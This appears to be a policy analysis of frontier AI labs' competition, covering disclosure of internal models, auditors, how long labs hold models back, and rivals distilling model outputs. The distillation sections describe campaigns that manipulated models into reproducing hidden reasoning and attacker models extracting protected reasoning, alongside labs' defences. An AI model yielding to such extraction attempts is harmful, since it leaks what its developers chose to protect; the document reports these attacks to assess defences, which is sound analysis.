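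A rival gains very little from these laws. California's summaries are confidential, and neither state requires a lab to hand over the evaluation data behind them. The EU code goes further by requiring model reports to describe how a lab has used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the detailed report is due only when the model reaches the market, and by then competitors can test the product itself.

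### What fuller disclosure would tell a rival

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes what a lab could report about its internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. It includes models the lab also sells, provided the lab uses them for sensitive work such as AI research. Otherwise a lab could avoid reporting on a model by selling it.

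Several of their questions bear on whether employees still understand the lab's methods. A lab would state how long its agents usually work without human steering, and what proportion of the changes to its frontier training process a human expert reviews. If that proportion fell from 90% to 20%, outsiders, including a rival's recruiters, could infer that far fewer employees understood the latest method. The lab would also state how many staff have access to its best internal models and how senior they are, which would interest recruiters too.

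The proposal covers what competitors might learn from disclosures. Disclosing how an internal model relates to the public ones could reveal a new pretraining run long before release. Describing where agents work in the training process could expose a use that nobody else had thought of. And if a lab showed that it was moving much of its compute from customers to internal research, others might feel they had to do the same, which would speed up the race even though the disclosure revealed no method.

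Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased system, Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. Its predecessors Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had scored 54.8% and 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Competitors learned that a better automated researcher existed and roughly how much better it was, though many of them would have guessed as much months earlier. They did not learn what had made it better.

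Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to auditors and regulators. For instance, a lab might publish only the trend in its compute use and show an auditor the figures under a confidentiality agreement. For capabilities, they suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

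Summaries can also make poor evidence look solid. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report summarised a survey of how its staff used AI. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. A reader with only the conclusion could not have discovered these problems.

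### Outside auditors

Labs have begun to accept external auditors. In September 2026 several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a voluntary commitment to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

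Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training details, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company.

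Every auditor is another person who could leak the method. In the invented lab where 20 people knew each part of the method, adding three auditors with the same knowledge and the same 5% chance of joining a rival would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 64% to 69%. If agents did most of the research and only three employees understood the method, adding three auditors would raise the chance from 14% to 26%. A heavily automated lab therefore has more reason to worry about auditors, but it also needs them most.

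In practice auditors would probably learn less than this suggests. Someone who reviews how quickly models are improving may never learn which setting makes a training method work. But auditors' knowledge is broad. For a single study, METR tested internal models and reviewed non-public evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Few employees of any lab have seen inside all four companies. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public one.

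An auditor that serves several labs is also an attractive target for hackers. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and run up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near misses and spent more on security. Attackers can steal a lab's secrets from any organisation that holds them, so auditors with deep access will need protection closer to a frontier lab's than to an ordinary nonprofit's.

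### Officials only, or everyone later

Auditors can tell the public whether a lab's claims seem justified, but they cannot fully replace open evidence. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, partly so that other labs can copy safety practices and test them on their own systems. Outside scientists could also join the discussion, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Confidential audits do little for any of these aims. Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property will require some redactions, and METR itself did not publish its prompts or code with an earlier investigation.

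Cotra's argument is strong for safety measures, because a better way to monitor agents is most useful if every lab adopts it, even when it also helps a follower automate its research. The argument is weaker for evidence about what causes faster progress. A government may need to know how a lab divides its compute to judge how soon a dangerous system could arrive, but a competitor could use the same numbers to speed up its own work.

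Publishing after a delay might satisfy both sides in some cases. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators about a model's origins first and the public a little later. When research moves faster, the same delay makes the information less useful to rivals, but also more out of date for the public. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to July 15, a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier. Officials would therefore need the details immediately, even if the public received them later.

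In November, the UK House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the case against publication did not apply to confidential disclosure to Parliament. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. In the United States, Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but has urged Congress to subpoena the full version.

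## What product releases reveal, and how long labs hold models back

Competitors can study a model once a lab sells access to it, even if the lab cuts pages from an auditor's report. On the day of release, they can test it on their own hardest problems, time its answers and see what the lab charges. Without copying anything, they learn that a capability is possible, roughly what it costs, and a little about how the lab achieved it.

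Knowing that something is possible helps a research manager decide where to spend compute. If one in five projects of some kind succeeds, the manager has to fund about five for each success. Once a rival's product shows that the goal is within reach, pursuing it becomes much less risky, though the manager still has to find a method that works.

Prices give a rough idea of running costs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for the company's 2026 flagship model. Unless OpenAI sells at a loss, running the model costs less than that. A rival that also measures the model's speed can guess at its size. Training costs are much harder to infer.

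Launch announcements often contain hints about how a model was trained. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, and that other models had for the first time played a significant part in supervising the training. A competitor could conclude that bigger runs still produce better models and that models are worth trying as supervisors, but it could not tell how long the run lasted or what the supervising models did.

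Labs now sometimes show what a model can do before they release it. On 8 September 2026, five days after Astra's debut, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Liberty (2026) notes in *Living One Model Ahead* that about 10,000 agents produced the solution, using a model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". An Anthropic mathematician also used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Rivals learned from both results that such models exist, but they could not test them or see a price.

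### How DeepSeek followed o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, while GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI also disclosed the general method, which was to use reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think before answering.

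OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users and showed them only a summary, listing competitive advantage among its reasons. But it published several complete examples that showed the model checking its work, noticing mistakes and trying another approach. It also charged customers for the hidden text, at $60 per million tokens, six times the price of the latest GPT-4o. The bill counted those tokens, so anyone could find out how much reasoning o1 had done on a problem.

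DeepSeek could therefore infer the goal, the broad method and the rough cost of using it. It still had to find out how to score the model's attempts. Many outsiders guessed that OpenAI graded each step of the reasoning, which it had published research on in 2023, or that the model searched a branching tree of possible steps. DeepSeek tried both and reported in its R1 paper that neither had worked well, though it did not rule them out for others.

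DeepSeek did succeed with a simpler method. It gave its base model, V3, problems whose answers a program could check. The model attempted each problem several times, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The score depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. During training, the model learned to reason at greater length without being shown examples, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

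The output of this first version, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek fixed that by training the base model on a few thousand readable worked solutions before the reinforcement learning, then adding more rounds of both kinds of training. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about the same as the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, and released the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025. It's hard to say how much of that speed DeepSeek owed to OpenAI. DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1, when it published its technique of comparing a group of attempts at the same problem. It may have learned from OpenAI's release how far to push a method it already had. It may also have gained something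 by training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

Later followers had an easier time because DeepSeek published its method and weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when it helps to keep weights private, concludes that R1's release shortened any advantage an American lab could gain by withholding a reasoning model. A leader can keep a method secret only until a follower finds and publishes it.

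The case is also unusually favourable to followers, because the method was short and the jump in scores was large. Agents in an automated lab might instead improve a model through hundreds of small changes, which a rival would need its own agents to search for one at a time.

### How long labs have held models back

Rivals usually don't get such clues until a lab releases the model. The length of this delay is hard to measure because labs have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally, as Charnock and colleagues point out. The table lists the clearest cases.

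| Model | First internal use | First access for outsiders | Hold-back period | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2022 | March 2023, general release | About six months | Safety research and risk assessment |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, selected partners only | Six weeks for partners; no general release | It could find and exploit unknown software flaws |
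| Claude Fable 5 | Not known | 9 June 2026, general release with some uses blocked | Not known | Blocks aimed at misuse and at speeding up other developers |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Weeks before launch" | 3 September 2026, selected organisations; paying customers soon after | Some weeks | Time for businesses to fix vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | By 8 September 2026 | Not known | Not known | None given |
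| Anthropic models affected by its release pause | Not known | General release paused, as announced on 30 November 2026 | Open-ended | Filters against misuse were not good enough |

The best-documented case is Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (2026) says the company spent 24 hours checking an early version for signs of dangerous behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Six weeks later, Anthropic gave access to partners that maintain important software, only for cybersecurity work.

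Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public fifteen weeks after its own staff first used a comparable model. But the release helped rivals that wanted an automated researcher much less than it helped other customers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026), Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that detect attempts at distillation and requests for help building frontier models, such as designing pretraining pipelines. Two days after the release, Anthropic was sending such requests to an older Opus model instead.

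Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack its safeguards. Whatever the motive, its own researchers could use the model for work that competitors could not. Most AI research was unaffected, and a rival might disguise its requests. Still, for the people most likely to use the model to catch up, the hold-back period was longer than the release date alone suggests.

### What a lab gains by waiting

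Stix and colleagues predicted that labs might sell less in order to compete better, and Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, has since described such a benefit. Two days after Astra's launch, Sottiaux posted that "Astra was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn’t generally available". Sottiaux added that the jump in productivity had let OpenAI bring some plans forward by six months.

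Sottiaux was promoting a product that had just gone on sale and was talking about OpenAI's plans in general, so the post is weak evidence about research. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access also gives researchers time to learn how to assign tasks and when to intervene, and that rivals cannot buy this experience along with the model. Mink adds that OpenAI has not published a measurement of any lead over its competitors.

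A lab can gain a good deal from short hold-back periods if they follow one another closely. Suppose its private model makes research 30% faster than the best model its rivals can use. The lab would gain just under two weeks of extra progress from six weeks of exclusive use, and nearly eight weeks from six months. If it always had its next model in use by the time it released the previous one, it would keep the 30% advantage all year and gain almost sixteen weeks. OpenAI was close to this position in September, when it had a much stronger model in use within days of Astra's debut.

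But rivals have strong models too. When Astra came out, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on its general index and level with OpenAI's previous flagship, according to Willison. By that measure, OpenAI's competitors could already buy something better. The index may not measure what made Astra useful for OpenAI's work. Still, a private model gives its owner a lead only if it is better than both the models on sale and those its rivals have not released.

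Labs also hold models back to prevent misuse. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release so that businesses could address vulnerabilities, because Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses such releases as a contest between an attacker and a defender. If the defender gets a new model first, the attacker is one generation behind, and attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.26 in the paper's main example. The benefit comes from the gap between the two sides' models, so the result supports giving defenders early access more than keeping a model inside the lab permanently.

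### Government review

Governments have also begun to affect release dates. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

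Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the order should go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

A review that delays only the sale of a model can help the lab that made it, because the lab's researchers can keep using it while officials test it. A 30-day review would take up most of a hold-back period as short as Mythos Preview's. If the lab would otherwise have released the model at once, the review would give it a month of exclusive use. Amodei has since proposed letting the government block internal use and training too, which would remove this advantage for any model the government considered too dangerous.

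### Why labs still release

Labs need revenue to pay for chips, and some of that revenue comes from competitors. Meta, for example, reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. If Anthropic stopped selling its best models, it would lose income, and Meta would lose a tool it could use to catch up. Which company would suffer more depends on how much of Meta's research is done with Claude.

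Labs also release models because they fear being overtaken. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a lab held a model back for six months, a rival could release something better in the meantime, leaving the lab with an outdated product and few new customers.

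Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced a delay in training its next model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors might have been expected to punish the delay, but they may have assumed that it would cost little. The company had been listed for less than two weeks, and one morning's trading is poor evidence of what shareholders would accept if sales began to fall.

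Holding models back could hurt a lab's recruiting, since researchers may prefer a lab whose work the world can see and use. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in the practice once candidates told them so. A lab known for holding back dangerous models might attract people for the same reason.

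### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers at frontier labs, universities and elsewhere whether labs would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected labs to keep such models internal, 4 expected public release, and 6 thought it would vary or that labs would do something in between. The paper also gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.

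Interviewees who expected secrecy mostly gave the same reasons as Stix and colleagues. Protecting a competitive advantage came up in twelve interviews and the shortage of compute in ten. Chips that serve customers cannot run research agents at the same time, and one former frontier-lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work that would otherwise take $1 million in researchers' salaries. The risk that others would copy or misuse a released model came up in six interviews.

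People in ten interviews cited the need for money as a reason for labs to release models. A startup founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because labs have to raise huge sums every year and show investors that revenue is growing. People in seven interviews mentioned government intervention, which one frontier-lab researcher imagined as an FBI raid. Others pointed out that labs know little about most industries and could earn more by selling to companies that do. Three researchers doubted that keeping a model internal would protect a lead for long, because staff leave, spies steal secrets and other labs make the same discoveries.

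The study is more useful for understanding the arguments than for judging how likely each outcome is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed were probably more interested in the subject than most. They spoke in August and September 2025, before any of the 2026 models in the table existed. The middle position has best matched events since then. One PhD student predicted that labs would keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones trained on their outputs, but Anthropic sold the same model with some uses blocked.

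*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who describe unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Staff at both companies are discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, mainly because they doubt anyone can control them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company's own use also carries risks.

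### Anthropic's pause and its 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. The pause delayed some launches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay to pretraining is a separate measure.

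In the same essay, Amodei announced a policy that is the opposite of holding models back for research. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

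If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview from the day staff first used it, Anthropic would have had four weeks of exclusive research use rather than six. The 14-day delay would make much less difference if Anthropic held a model back for several months. If Anthropic released a model immediately, its customers could use it for AI research two weeks before Anthropic could, except where classifiers blocked them.

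Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the second generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. A lab that waits alone also gives up part of its lead. Other labs might join in, since OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

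### Whether hold-back periods are getting longer

If labs were holding models back for longer, the time between first internal use and general release would grow from one model to the next. Public models would fall further behind internal ones on the same tests, and releases would come less often but bring bigger improvements. Labs might also use a growing share of their compute to run models that nobody outside the lab can use.

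The dates in the table do not show this. Outsiders waited six months for GPT-4 but only some weeks for Astra and six weeks for Mythos Preview, which then went only to selected partners. Even if progress is now twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, six weeks covers only as much progress as twelve weeks did before, which is less than half of GPT-4's wait. However, OpenAI spent GPT-4's six months largely on safety work, while the 2026 models were doing useful research and engineering before outsiders got access.

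A few released models are also a biased sample, because they exclude any model a lab is still holding back. If a lab had released three models after six weeks each and had held a fourth for twenty weeks so far, the average for the released models would still be six weeks. Mills's sources suggest that both OpenAI and Anthropic have models like the fourth. A fair count would include every model in internal use and record how long it has already waited.

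*Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when customers can use it online, when its weights become available, and when a given kind of user can run it. For a frontier lab, the record would also need an earlier date, when the lab first used the model internally. It would help to add the date when outsiders can use the model to build other frontier models, because for Fable 5 that came after general release, if it came at all.

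The evidence that labs are restricting releases more is stronger than the evidence that they are delaying them longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the general public, whereas the 2026 releases began with selected partners or blocked certain uses. Anthropic's pause could soon lengthen the delays too. If a model that its staff were already using on 30 November is still unavailable at the end of May 2027, Anthropic will have held it back longer than OpenAI held back GPT-4.

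## Training on a rival's model outputs

Labs routinely distil their own large models, using the outputs to train smaller, cheaper models that they then sell. Followers do the same with other companies' models, often against the seller's terms.

### What the student learns to match

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and there may be 100,000 or more of them. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a form of distillation in 2015 in which the student learns to match all these probabilities. Training works by reducing a number called the loss. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), the loss at each step is

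Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)], added up over every token *v* in the vocabulary.

It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge.

A follower that has only the teacher's text must use a simpler loss. If the teacher wrote token *y*, the loss at that step is

−log *q*(*y*),

which is small when the student also considered *y* likely. Labs use the same formula in pretraining, with text from the internet in place of the teacher's.

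With unlimited text, both formulas would produce the same student, because the average of −log *q*(*y*) over everything the teacher might write equals the first loss plus a quantity that depends only on the teacher and that training the student cannot change. With limited text, the student learns more slowly from written answers than from the full probabilities. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "because" 70% of the time, "since" 20% and "as" 10%. The full probabilities give the student all three numbers at once, but a written answer contains only one of the words, so the student has to see many similar sentences before it gets the proportions right.

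Companies that sell access to a model usually return only text, or text with a few probabilities. The forum post *Thoughts on knowledge distillation* points out that OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens, too few to capture the finer detail. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, concludes that the original distillation technique is impossible through such interfaces. When labs accuse one another of distillation, they mean training on a model's text output.

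### What hidden reasoning removes

A student model trained only on a reasoning model's final answers might learn that the solution to a problem is 204, but not the steps that lead there. OpenAI hid these steps from the start with o1. Google at first showed its Gemini models' reasoning, then quickly hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects.

Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the first scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity tasks, and the students that saw exact reasoning also did better.

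Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but a student model that scores 71.8% after training on summaries is still useful. How much of the benefit remains depends on how well the student performed before this training.

Distillers also try to recover a model's reasoning. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude to write out the thinking behind answers it had already given. An explanation written afterwards may differ from the original reasoning, but a student model can still learn from it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July 2026, manipulated its models into reproducing their hidden reasoning without breaking any encryption or entering any database.

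### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. In a letter dated 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, the bottom of the range Interconnects suggests.

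| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of tools | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks | 288 billion |

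SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, counts at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts in total. The company figures add up to slightly more, 45.35 million, because Anthropic rounded its February total down to 16 million.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A rival that already has accounts and software in place can therefore start collecting a new model's outputs almost immediately.

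The Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, which would be unremarkable for a programmer working with a coding agent. The campaign stands out only when someone compares thousands of accounts and notices that their requests are similar.

The amount of text is large for training on worked examples but small for pretraining. Lambert helped build Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used 20 billion tokens of worked examples at the stage where this kind of data matters most. Alibaba's 288 billion would be about fourteen times as much. Even if the average exchange had only 1,000 tokens, the total would be 29 billion. But DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the campaign could not have replaced pretraining. At $50 per million tokens, the price OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra's output, 288 billion tokens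 would cost about $14 million, an inexpensive way for a company short of chips to use another company's.

These figures come from Anthropic, which is making the accusations. It attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies, and SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also has a political interest in the findings, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes them more necessary. Its February post includes no response from the three labs, and Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters about the letter.

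However, Chinese researchers have described the practice in their own papers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The papers confirm that Chinese labs distil American models, but they don't confirm the scale Anthropic alleges.

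In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). In private talks in Chengdu that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. After the advisory, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

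### What passes from teacher to student

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of specific abilities, the training closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, but many of their answers were wrong. Starting with a better base model helped more than training on more of ChatGPT's output.

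Distillation worked much better once the teachers were reasoning models. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples (around 4 billion tokens), most of which included R1's reasoning. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead of R1's outputs.

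Smaller students still performed considerably worse. In Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the 32-billion-parameter student 62.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8%. The smallest student came much closer to R1 on a standard set of mathematics problems, scoring 83.9% against R1's 97.3%. Distillation seems to transfer ways of working through a problem better than knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

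Students also tend to pick up only what the examples contain. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* trained OpenAI's open-weight model on DeepSeek's answers about other subjects, then compared the models on 152 pairs of matched questions, such as one about the Great Leap Forward and one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. On the core political questions, DeepSeek's treatment of Chinese and foreign subjects differed by 45 points on a 100-point scale. Every student stayed within one point of where it had started. This agrees with the 2023 finding that imitation helps little outside the subjects it covers.

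Reinforcement learning also limits distillation because the student must learn from its own attempts, and generating those uses most of the compute. The teacher can still help by writing problems or grading answers, and Anthropic says the Chinese labs used Claude for both. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that the grading had much effect, because the samples were few and strong models are too expensive to use that way.

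Lambert writes that open projects have struggled to improve their student models by switching to stronger teacher models, and that a smaller, unexpected teacher often works better. Students also sometimes overtake their teachers. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which Interconnects credits largely to good distillation from internal versions of Opus.

### How well the defences work

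Labs defend themselves by checking who opens an account, looking for patterns across accounts, restricting what the model reveals, and changing its output to make it less useful for training another model. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and startup accounts, the types distillers had exploited most, and began sharing technical evidence with other labs and cloud companies. It was still developing ways to alter outputs without making them worse for ordinary customers.

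By October, Anthropic reported much better results. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers were harvesting 90% to 99% less data. According to the paper, new customers can no longer edit the record of a conversation that contains protected reasoning. Classifiers also block attempts to extract that reasoning, and they wrongly stop fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, so repeated attempts cost money. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

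OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a similar combination of measures. O'Shei reports that in an internal test, attacks extracted protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time and from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2% of the time. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, says that six AI models acted as the attackers and that OpenAI was banning between a few thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week.

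Anthropic can count only the data taken by distillers it has identified, so a campaign that has learned to avoid detection would make its defences look more effective than they are. OpenAI's test measures how well its model resists six known attackers, but new attackers will try other methods. The improvement also came late for Astra, which had been on sale for about ten weeks when its successor appeared, and distillers keep whatever they had collected by then.

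Distillers can also get around a lab's defences by buying conversations from companies that resell access to its models or build products on them. These companies hold large stores of conversations, and Martindale says such sales are hard to stop. Distillers can also move to a lab with weaker protection, which is one reason Anthropic wants others to adopt its methods. According to Interconnects, preventing distillation entirely is almost impossible while a lab sells general access.

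The defences have drawbacks for the lab and its customers. Distillers pay for what they use, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, one trillion tokens would be 100 million exchanges, more than twice the number in Anthropic's public accusations. Either the exchanges were much longer than that or the known campaigns were a small part of the total. O'Shei objects to hiding the model's reasoning. Customers pay for it and need it, he argues, because it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions.

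### How much of the catch-up it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one of several factors, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic wrote in a February post that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted. None of these sources has published an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation.

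Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a lab reach broad capabilities near the frontier with several times less compute, and with far less if the lab cares only about narrow skills. Part of the evidence comes from Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on distillation's effect. If distillation reduced the compute needed fourfold, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform like one with two-fifths, which is a big gain but would still leave it behind.

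Lambert debated the question in September with Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads the Epoch AI team that studies such trends and had commented on a draft of Epoch's estimate. In writing, Lambert gives distillation a smaller role than Epoch AI does, arguing that it mattered more when labs improved a base model mainly by training it on good answers than it does now, when so much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. Lambert says a lab that has trained on a teacher's answers still has "A TON of work" to do to match the best Chinese models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further and calls the effect oversold, but accepts that a frontier model's answers are an efficient way to start teaching a student model to reason.

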